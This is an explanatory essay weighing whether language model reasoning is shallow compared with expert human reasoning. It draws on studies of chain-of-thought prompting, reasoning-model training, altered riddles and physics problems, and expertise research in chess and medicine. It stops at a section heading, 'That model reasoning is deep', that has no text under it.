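# Whether language model reasoning is fast and fluent but shallow compared with expert human reasoning

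## What the claim says and how models produce reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them questions that used to go to a specialist, such as what might be causing a set of symptoms or whether a contract clause would hold up in court. The answers usually read well and often arrive within seconds, but many researchers, doctors and lawyers judge the reasoning in them to be shallow compared with an expert's. Others reply that the models' results have already refuted this, or that the comparison with people makes little sense as it stands.

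The claim has four parts: language model reasoning is fast, it is fluent, it is shallow, and it is shallower than an expert's. Any of these could be true without the others.

Hardly anyone disputes that language models are fluent, meaning that their text reads well whether or not it is right. When a person writes a clear, well-organised explanation, that is some evidence that they have thought about the subject, since it is hard to write one otherwise. It is much weaker evidence when the writer is a model, which has learned from a vast number of clear explanations and can produce polished prose around a wrong answer. Lewis, a researcher who tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on analogy problems, warned in IEEE Spectrum that very fluent output makes it easy to credit a model with more than it is doing. Those models did well on standard analogy problems but far worse than people on new variants,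 though Lewis allowed that later models might do better.

The claim compares models with experts, but studies differ a good deal in whom they use as the expert. Some use online volunteers or students. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take GPQA Diamond, a hard test in physics, chemistry and biology, and o1 outscored them. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve. Two years later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six much stronger models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees. The two results are compatible because an exam question usually comes with the relevant facts already selected and a settled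 answer, while experts spend a good part of their working day getting a problem to that point.

### Four senses of "shallow"

"Shallow" is the vaguest word in the claim. Critics use it in at least four senses, and people often cite evidence for one sense in arguments about another.

Reasoning can be shallow because it has *few steps*, meaning few inferences that each depend on the one before. A model is shallow in this sense if it can do each step separately but its accuracy collapses as the number of dependent steps grows. Correct answers to problems that need many such steps, and that offer no shortcut, are evidence against this kind of shallowness. The length of the text is a poor guide, because a model can write three pages in which nothing depends on anything else. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) proposes a stricter criterion. It treats reasoning as a search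 through a series of states, where each state determines what to do next and the search ends at the first state that meets a stopping condition for the problem. Both the path and its length then depend on the problem, so a procedure that always takes exactly five steps fails the criterion, however good its answers are.

A model may also rely on *surface cues*, which are features such as wording or answer format that tend to accompany the right answer without making it right. The usual way to detect this is an altered-problem test, which changes a known problem so that memorised patterns mislead but sound reasoning still works. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides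 out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The more closely a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more often it solved that riddle and the more often it failed the altered version, which is strong evidence that models follow surface cues. However, this evidence only covers quick answers, because the researchers asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, with every model's extended reasoning off. Even under these conditions, one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the literal reading on most of the altered riddles. A model's reasoning would seem less shallow in this sense if it stayed accurate when the wording changed, and if its answers changed when the substance changed but the wording did not.

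*Little self-checking* means failing to keep rival hypotheses open, notice errors or revise a conclusion. A model shows this when it keeps its first idea despite contrary evidence, or when it carries an error planted early in its working through to the conclusion. Correcting a wrong start before answering is evidence of self-checking. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* (2025) compares about 170,000 pieces of written reasoning from 17 models with 54 records of people thinking aloud. People nested problems within problems and monitored their own progress, while the models mostly moved forward from one step to the next. The gap was widest on ill-structured problems. Fifty-four records are a small sample for generalizing about people, but the direction of the difference fits what many professionals complain about.

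The last sense, *no grasp of why*, means reaching answers without the causes or principles that explain them and extend to new cases. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises the possibility that models do this. This sense is the hardest of the four to test, since a model could answer correctly with or without the principle. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of an exam question asking for the name of the fallacy in which a lack of evidence proves something. Someone who has never met the term can hardly work it out, so a right answer is no evidence of reasoning. New cases give better evidence. A model that succeeds on familiar problems but fails on an unfamiliar one under the same principle probably lacks the principle, as does one that cannot tell which change in the facts would reverse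 its conclusion. Success on cases far from anything in the training data suggests that the model has the principle. Mitchell also notes that the lack may not always matter, since AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to work even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It converts the text so far into numbers and runs them through a fixed stack of layers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each pass uses the same number of layers, whether the next token is easy or hard to predict, which limits how many steps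 that each depend on the one before can be carried out in a single pass.

For example, in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave a word problem to a version of GPT-3 that was then a few months old. A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. Asked for the price of the rice cooker, GPT-3 answered $160, but the correct answer is $80.

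In a direct answer like this one, the model has only the question and the first few words of its own sentence to work from when it produces the number. To get the number right, it has to subtract 40 from 200 and halve the result without writing out either step. Subtraction alone gives 160. Hagendorff and Fabi also tested GPT-3 on problems of this type without the "more than" phrase, which require only subtraction, and it got every one right. GPT-3 seems to have been answering that easier question in the original problems too.

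Now suppose the model writes out some working first. If the rice cooker costs *r*, the food processor costs *r* + 40, so together they cost 2*r* + 40 = 200. Then 2*r* = 160, and *r* = 80. Each token still comes from a single forward pass, but by the time the model has to produce the final number, "2*r* = 160" is already in the text, so it only has to halve 160, which was the wrong answer before.

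A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM model to write one by putting eight worked examples before each question. Without retraining, PaLM reached the highest score then recorded on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Researchers disagree about how far the written steps produce the answer.

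Wei and colleagues used prompting to get a model to write out a chain of reasoning, but reasoning models are trained to produce one. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first available to the public. On that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, it solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily as it spent longer on a problem. OpenAI kept the raw chains hidden and said only that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

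DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a fuller account of how such training works. For each question the training program samples 16 responses from the model and checks the final answers against the known solution. A response earns reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, and nothing at all for the quality of the reasoning. The program then compares each response with the other 15 by computing

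A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the response's own reward, and adjusts the model so that responses with a high A become more likely. Under this regime the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and its AIME score went from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, with a sudden rise in the word "wait", although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of checking at this stage. Writing "wait" is cheap, so the gain in accuracy is the better evidence that something useful was going on. All of it came from problems with answers a computer could verify, and the result leaves open whether the same habits carry over to a diagnosis or a legal opinion.

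Many current systems are agents, in which a model works in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, the software runs it (a web search or a piece of code, for example), and the result goes back into the text for the next forward pass. Some agents also use outside checkers such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides the model and verifies what it produces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes that explanation for the company's solution of a well-known geometry problem in May 2026. Bubeck attributes the solution to the model's own chain of thought and remarks that people do not use Lean when they reason.

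The disagreement affects whether the claim is about the model alone or the whole system that uses it. A system that generates fifty answers and discards the forty-nine that fail a check can be very reliable even if its model is shallow in every sense above. Judging the model alone makes sense when the question is how the model works. But when deciding whether to rely on the system, it makes more sense to include the check, just as we include a physician's use of blood tests when judging how well they diagnose patients.

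### System 1 and System 2

Discussions of model reasoning often borrow two terms from psychology, System 1 for quick, automatic intuition and System 2 for slow, effortful deliberation. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the terms famous, but the idea is older. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the modern versions to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s and to later theories such as Sloman's (1996), which contrasted an associative system that uses similarity with a rule-based system that uses symbols. Psychologists still argue over whether people have two distinct systems.

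*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual mapping in AI, which puts a model's direct answers under System 1 and step-by-step methods, including agents, under System 2. The mapping is useful but somewhat misleading, because the two kinds of thinking are supposed to differ in kind in people, while a model produces the first token of a direct answer and the thousandth token of a long chain with the same sort of forward pass. Only the number of passes and the text they work from change. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) accordingly calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it describes how the outputs behave and not the computation that produces them.

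*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared ten OpenAI models with 455 people on a set of trick questions. The set included 150 problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one problem of this kind, a patch of lilies doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days. The tempting answer for when it covers half the lake is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. The researchers wrote new versions of every problem so that the models could not simply recall the published ones.

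| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models fell for the tricks more often than people did, but ChatGPT largely avoided these errors. Nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's responses and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included written reasoning steps, so the obvious explanation for the improvement was chain of thought. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) reports Kosinski's view that the models have no "internal reasoning loops" and can slow down only by writing out their reasoning.

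Hagendorff and colleagues found only partial support for that explanation. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra raised its score from 5% to 28%. But when the researchers forbade the ChatGPT models to show any working, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%, so the models' direct answers had improved too. A further experiment suggests that they may have learned better surface cues. Two solved examples raised GPT-3's score from 2% to 92% on a type of problem whose answer is always the length of time mentioned in the question. The researchers acknowledge that the ChatGPT models may have met enough similar problems in training to answer from memory. A high score on this test therefore doesn't rule out reliance on surface cues.

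The other 50 questions are harder to explain away like that because they have no common template. Each contains a false assumption, as in the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3 caught the false assumption in 18% of these questions and ChatGPT-4 in 88%. The researchers also asked about each relevant fact separately and counted an answer as a lapse only if the model got the fact right, so missing knowledge does not explain GPT-3's lapses. When they added an instruction to check the question for invalid assumptions, GPT-3's score tripled to 54%. This is among the clearest examples in the literature of a model doing little self-checking, though a single added sentence corrected much of the problem.

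Later work shows that writing out reasoning does not by itself stop a model from relying on surface cues. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports a test that changed the mathematics of such problems while keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, averaged 10.0%. It took many steps, but most of its errors came from applying the method that fitted the original problem. Newer models can also still favor the intuitive answer, at least before they learn to write out their reasoning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) follows two sizes of the open model OLMo3 through their initial training on text. On the bat-and-ball problem, on which the rice-cooker problem is based, the smaller model mostly keeps giving the intuitive answer, while the larger one, after enough training, switches back and forth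 between the intuitive answer and the correct one.

### Whether models are still fast

Language models can now produce tokens quickly and still take a long time to finish a task, so it is no longer fair to call them all fast, as it was in 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30% faster than the previous versions, with an optional mode that speeds it up by as much as 2.5 times. It also describes the models spending 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1990s, so this work was more translation than discovery. Developers can also set how much reasoning a current model does before it replies, from none to high, so speed depends on the setting as well as the model.

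The best-known measure of long tasks, the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, does not show how long a model thinks. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. METR also reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

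## How human experts reason

Psychologists have compared experts with beginners since the 1940s, and they have found that experts are often fast and that a large part of their advantage comes from recognising what kind of situation they are in. Much of this research doesn't fit the view that experts reason by slow, careful deduction, working through more possibilities than a beginner could and following each one further. People who call a model's reasoning shallower than an expert's often assume that view.

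### Recognition in chess and physics

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered better moves than weaker players did, though both groups considered roughly the same number of moves and looked roughly as far ahead. The masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. Of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master evidently did not have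 a better general memory.

To explain the master's advantage, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between the pieces each player recalled. They treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two remembered groups, or chunks. The master's first few chunks were larger than the other players', and more than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, such as a castled king with its pawns. The master also recalled more chunks than the others, which Chase and Simon had not expected and could not fully explain. The study had only three players, and later researchers found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, but the advantage on real positions has held up well. Chase and Simon argued that years of practice turn slow deduction into something closer to perception.

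Physicists do something similar with written problems. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with inclined planes or those with rotating objects, while the PhD students grouped problems that fall under the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had little in common. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because finding the law takes more work than noticing an inclined plane.

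In a second study, similar to an altered-problem test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 physics problems in which the same objects appeared but different laws applied. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One undergraduate sorted the problems entirely by appearance, and put two momentum problems under energy because their wording was about energy. A physics professor sorted all but one by the law that governs them.

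Experts use surface features too. When Chi and colleagues asked experts and novices to circle the words that showed how hard a problem was, the experts nearly always circled words that the novices had also circled, but they drew different conclusions from them. One physicist thought of the conservation of energy as soon as she read that a block is dropped from a height. She then read on to see whether the problem had a clear before and after and whether any energy was lost along the way. On average, she named a candidate law after reading a fifth of a problem and used the rest to test it. Starting from surface cues is therefore a sign of shallowness only when the cue settles the answer and nothing afterwards could overturn it.

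The contrast between experts and novices is also less sharp than these small studies suggest. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that physics experts relied mainly on the underlying principle but did clearly worse when surface similarities were misleading. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave the sorting task to three whole classes and got different results from Chi and colleagues, whose eight undergraduates may not have represented beginners well.

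### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Medicine seems a better place to look for deliberate reasoning, since a doctor has to gather the evidence as well as interpret it. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors and medical students to think aloud while questioning actors who played patients. The classic account is *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka. Doctors formed a few hypotheses within the first minutes and used them to decide what to ask next, rather than collecting all the facts before reasoning from them.

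The researchers had hoped to identify the experts' method so that medical schools could teach it. But Schmidt and Mamede (2020) recount in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* that students used the same method, and the experts had better hypotheses. Elstein also found that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict their performance on another, and later researchers found this even within a single specialty. If diagnosis depended mostly on general reasoning skill, a doctor who did well on one case should have done well on the next.

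The early hypotheses are often right. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* examined 119 visits to primary care doctors. In that 1988 study, the doctors hypothesized the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78% of the visits, and from the patient's history in another 16%. The physical examination mostly helped them rule out alternatives. Some critics doubted that this process was hypothesis testing. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, the medical educator Christine McGuire objected in 1985 that a diagnosis that occurs to a doctor within moments looks more like pattern-matching.

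*A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen, 1990) argues that experienced doctors store diseases as patterns called *illness scripts*, which are mental outlines of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how the patient then looks and feels. A script contains surprisingly little about biological causes and a lot about circumstances. Doctors build scripts by seeing patients, and remembered patients can also serve as scripts.

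*How expertise develops in medicine* (Schmidt and Rikers, 2007) illustrates the difference between student and expert reasoning with the case of a feverish young man who has needle marks on his arm. A sixth-year student explains that dirty needles let bacteria into the blood, that antibodies then cause the fever and chills, and that toxins from the bacteria widen the arteries and lower the blood pressure. A specialist in internal medicine says that the patient is a drug user with sepsis from contaminated needles. The word "sepsis" covers everything in the student's explanation, even though the student's answer looks deeper.

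The circumstances in a script are important in diagnosis. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes an experiment in which family doctors briefly saw 32 cases, each consisting of a patient's chart, a photograph and the main complaint. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost 40% correctly and inexperienced ones 27%. In a later experiment with similar cases, the experienced doctors were about twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but the difference vanished when the researchers removed everything except the complaint. The experienced doctors had been using facts such as age, occupation and earlier illnesses, which make a disease more or less likely without causing it.

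Experts rarely mention causes when they diagnose routine cases, but they still have the causal knowledge. When researchers asked doctors, trainees and students to explain 20 clinical concepts in terms of the underlying biology, the doctors gave the best explanations. Doctors also mention more biology when a case is difficult or outside their specialty. Schmidt and Boshuizen describe this knowledge as layered, with experts falling back on an older layer when the newer one fails. Researchers have not settled how much of it experts use in routine cases. Schmidt and Rikers report that experts were quicker with basic biology than advanced students, which their theory had not predicted.

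### Knowing when to slow down

Recognition can be extremely quick. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists who saw an image for a fifth of a second detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy. That is impressive for a glance but far too low for a diagnosis, so a good radiologist has to know when to look again. Doctors do shift towards deliberate analysis when a case is complex or when they suspect it will cause trouble.

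Slowing down helps even people with long experience. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* reports that kidney specialists and trainees both made better diagnoses when they analysed their first ideas. In *Hypothesis Generation and the Coordination of Theory and Evidence*, the least experienced trainees responded to contrary evidence by adjusting their first hypothesis, ignoring the evidence or reinterpreting it to fit. Trainees one stage further on kept several hypotheses at once to account for different findings.

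Doctors apparently have to know what else a diagnosis could be before they can doubt it at the right moment. Schmidt and Mamede are sceptical that this kind of self-checking can be learned separately from the subject. Courses on clinical reasoning and cognitive bias have had little or no effect on trainees' diagnoses whenever researchers measured it, but teaching doctors which features distinguish diseases that look alike did make them more resistant to bias.

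People can also go faster without abandoning step-by-step reasoning. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (2025), Prystawski and Goodman taught online volunteers about a row of five lights in which each light always matched its neighbour or always did the opposite. The volunteers learned the neighbouring pairs and then predicted any light from any other. Half of them, 81 people, had only five seconds for each answer. Accuracy fell under the time limit at every distance, including between neighbours. Prystawski and Goodman had expected the limit to ruin predictions about distant lights, which take several steps, but to do little harm to those about neighbours.

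The results fit a simple model in which people under pressure take the same steps but get each one wrong more often. Suppose that the chance of an error at each step is *p*. Two errors cancel out, because each one only swaps on and off, so a prediction that takes *n* steps is correct with probability

(1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*n*) / 2.

If *p* is 10%, a one-step prediction is right 90% of the time and a four-step prediction about 70%. If *p* is 30%, the figures are 70% and 51%, so the four-step prediction is barely better than a coin toss. Prystawski and Goodman got a similar pattern from small language models by reading off each step's answer before the forward pass had gone through all the layers. The task was very simple, though, and had no tempting wrong answer like the one in the rice-cooker problem. The experiment shows that a quick answer can also come from hurried reasoning, but it doesn't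 rule out that people sometimes switch to intuition.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust quick expert judgment. Gary Klein admired the intuitions of people he studied, such as experienced firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment. They set out to map their disagreement and found less of it than they expected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

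An environment can be regular and still uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good play improves the odds in a way that players can learn. The future price of a single share offers no comparable pattern to learn, so someone can pick shares for decades without becoming skilled at it. Feedback also varies widely, even within a profession. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom learn which abnormalities they missed. People can feel just as sure of an intuition that they had no way of learning, so confidence doesn't show that the environment was regular or the feedback adequate.

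Very simple methods can beat experts when conditions are poor. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. A formula that adds up a few numbers is shallow, but it weighs the same facts the same way each time, which people find hard to do. So if a language model outperforms experts at this kind of prediction, that is a good reason to use it, but only very weak evidence that it reasons deeply.

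Recognition can also mislead experts in their own field. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed this in 2008 with chess positions that had a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the familiar win, strong players said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. In related experiments, when the familiar solution was present, experts performed like players three standard deviations below them in skill. However, the effect was weaker in stronger players, so greater expertise seems to protect against fixation more than it causes it.

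Superficial resemblance also affects medical diagnosis. In an experiment that Schmidt and Boshuizen describe, first-year medical students diagnosed skin conditions with the diagnostic rules in front of them. They were right 94% of the time if they had earlier practised on a similar-looking case of the same disease, and 38% of the time if the similar-looking case had been a different disease. Experiments with experts gave similar results. Schmidt and Mamede add that even an irrelevant resemblance, such as two patients having the same occupation, can affect a diagnosis. Since people, including trained ones, also fail because of surface cues, a comparison with language models has to measure how often each does so.

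Experts cannot always say how they reached a conclusion. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason. The shoppers were not experts, but Chase and Simon likewise thought that a chess player's perception of the board is probably too fast for the player to observe. An expert's explanation may therefore leave out much of what produced the judgment, so it is a doubtful standard for a model's written reasoning.

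### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should test experts in their own specialty and on many cases, because success on one case is a weak guide to success on the next. The label "expert" also needs some care. In a study by Chi and colleagues, a graduate student put four of 20 physics problems under the wrong law, while a professor misplaced only one, although the professor had already spent time thinking about how to solve them.

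Experts and models should get the same task and the same information, of the kind experts normally use. The family doctors lost their entire advantage over less experienced colleagues when they saw only the patient's complaint. A study that gives a doctor and a model the same bare summary treats them equally, but it removes what the doctor's experience would have contributed. Giving both a full chart is better, and letting both question the patient is better still, because much of what Elstein saw doctors do was decide what to ask.

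Graders should also be careful about rewarding long explanations, since the student said much more about the feverish patient than the specialist did. They can learn more by checking whether the answer is right and whether it changes sensibly when new evidence arrives. The script concordance test, an exam based on illness scripts, tries to measure this in doctors.

Equal time is the hardest condition to define, because a model can write more in a minute than a doctor can read. A shared time limit makes sense for decisions with a real deadline, such as those in an emergency room. For other decisions, it mostly measures how badly people reason in a hurry, so it is fairer to let the model and the expert each take as long as they normally would and report how long each took.

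## The three main views

Quanta Magazine reports that nobody in the dispute over language model reasoning denies that reasoning models can produce significant and accurate answers. The disagreement is over how the models reach those answers and how much that matters. Some researchers think the process is shallow even when the answer is right, while others think the answers are now too good to have come from a shallow process. A third group thinks both camps start from a mistaken picture of how people reason.

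### That model reasoning is shallow

Subbarao Kambhampati's background is in planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal and can guarantee that the sequence works. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models instead perform what he calls *approximate retrieval*. A language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, so unlike a database, it cannot guarantee an exact copy even of text that appeared many times in its training data. Kambhampati thinks this explains both why models can produce new combinations and why they make things up.

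Approximate retrieval can look much like reasoning. Kambhampati's example is the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who were asked it had to think, but now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model has trained on far more of those lists than any candidate could read.

Kambhampati also distinguishes knowing what a plan should include from putting together a plan that works. A model can list everything that a trip to Rome involves, but someone still has to check that the itinerary doesn't schedule a museum visit for a day when the museum is closed. He suspects that many reports that models can plan come from tasks without such conflicts, or from tasks where a person resolved the conflicts by prompting the model until it got the answer right.

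To test for retrieval, his group took puzzles about stacking blocks and disguised the names of the objects and actions. Planning software can still solve the disguised puzzles, but GPT-4 went from solving about a third of 600 puzzles to solving one. Reasoning models did much better. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. Still, changing the names should make no difference to a system that works from the structure of the puzzle.

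They attribute the improvement to training by reward, which they say turns reasoning into retrieval. After enough rounds of rewarding correct attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, the model readily produces what it once reached only by trial and checking. This works only if at least one attempt is correct, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. The training must also proceed in stages, because a model that has learned to multiply numbers of one length soon fails on longer ones. Kambhampati calls the limit that training has reached so far the *inference horizon*, beyond which the model can no longer follow the steps reliably.

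If he is right, models should improve quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and they have. By the same logic, they should improve more slowly in work such as diagnosis or legal advice, which often has no automatic check to train against.

Kambhampati does not think that the chain of thought records a derivation. He and his colleagues treat it as an addition *A* to the original prompt *T* that makes a correct answer more likely:

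P(correct answer | *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer | *T*).

Training searches for additions *A* that satisfy this inequality, whether or not they make sense to a reader. Kambhampati compares the extra tokens to words people mumble to jog their memory. In a later position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the tokens may bring an unfamiliar problem closer to those in the training data.

He told Quanta that describing a real derivation would be much harder for a model than guessing the solution. This is plausible for short problems, but when a problem needs more dependent steps than fit into one forward pass, guessing directly may well be harder. A more serious difficulty is that if every new success shows only that the horizon has moved, no result can count against approximate retrieval. The retrieved pieces could also be as small as single valid inferences, which a model puts together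 in the right order for a problem that nobody has solved. It is hard to say how that would differ from reasoning, since people also learn most of their inferences from others. Kambhampati and colleagues conceded in 2025 that it was still unsettled whether reasoning models had moved beyond retrieval.

Melanie Mitchell takes a more cautious position. When Quanta asked her what researchers know, she said that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary language models on reasoning tasks. She added that the chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer, and that much of it isn't useful, because researchers can take it out. These points undermine the argument that the reasoning is deep because the chain of thought reads like careful thought. They don't show that the reasoning is shallow, since a model could reason well and leave a poor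 record of it.

Mitchell worries about trusting models that are right for the wrong reasons, because they may fail unexpectedly where nobody can easily check them. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, is more concerned with the people who read the answers. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows exactly how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations might persuade a patient until the patient learned this. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors use the word *epistemia* for what happens when plausible language takes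 the place of evaluating a claim, and people feel they know something they haven't judged. A chatbot gives its users one finished answer instead of the several documents a search engine would leave them to compare.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgment into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and argue that language models have only a statistical counterpart to each. Two of the differences bear on depth. They argue that people reason with causal models while language models rely on correlations in text, which would leave them unable to understand why things happen. They also argue that people can notice their own uncertainty and withhold judgment, while a language model produces "I'm not sure" only as a likely sequence of words.

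Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a similar argument about explanations. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it rained, then consider whether a sprinkler fits the facts better. They think models can produce the guess because human writing is full of such guesses, but that models do not test it against reality. They credit any test an agent runs to the software around the model.

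*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment behind epistemia. Six models and 50 people rated the credibility of news outlets and justified their ratings. The models often matched expert ratings, but according to Quattrociocchi, the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, while people referred to outside facts, earlier events and experience.

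An earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), reports results for three models that saw only the homepages of 2,302 news sites. They flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. But one of them, GPT-4o mini, also flagged a third of the reliable sites, and all three wrongly flagged right-leaning sites more often than others. When the models picked out words from unreliable sites that had shaped their ratings, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were among the most common. A politician's name is a surface cue, so the models seem to have been shallow in that sense here.

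The study shows less about how people and models differ, because it compares the reasons they gave. People's stated reasons can leave out what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson found with shoppers. Loru and colleagues write only that models "may rely" on associations between words, whereas Quattrociocchi writes in Scientific American that models cannot carry out the human steps at all.

Epistemia is hard to test by checking whether a model's answers are accurate, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that it persists even when they are. That would make sense if it were a fact about readers, and in Scientific American Quattrociocchi does call it a flaw in how people interpret models. But in the longer paper, he and his colleagues deny that it is a psychological quirk and attribute it to the models' architecture. The warning to readers could be right even if model reasoning were deep,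 since a patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis has not judged it independently.

### That model reasoning is deep

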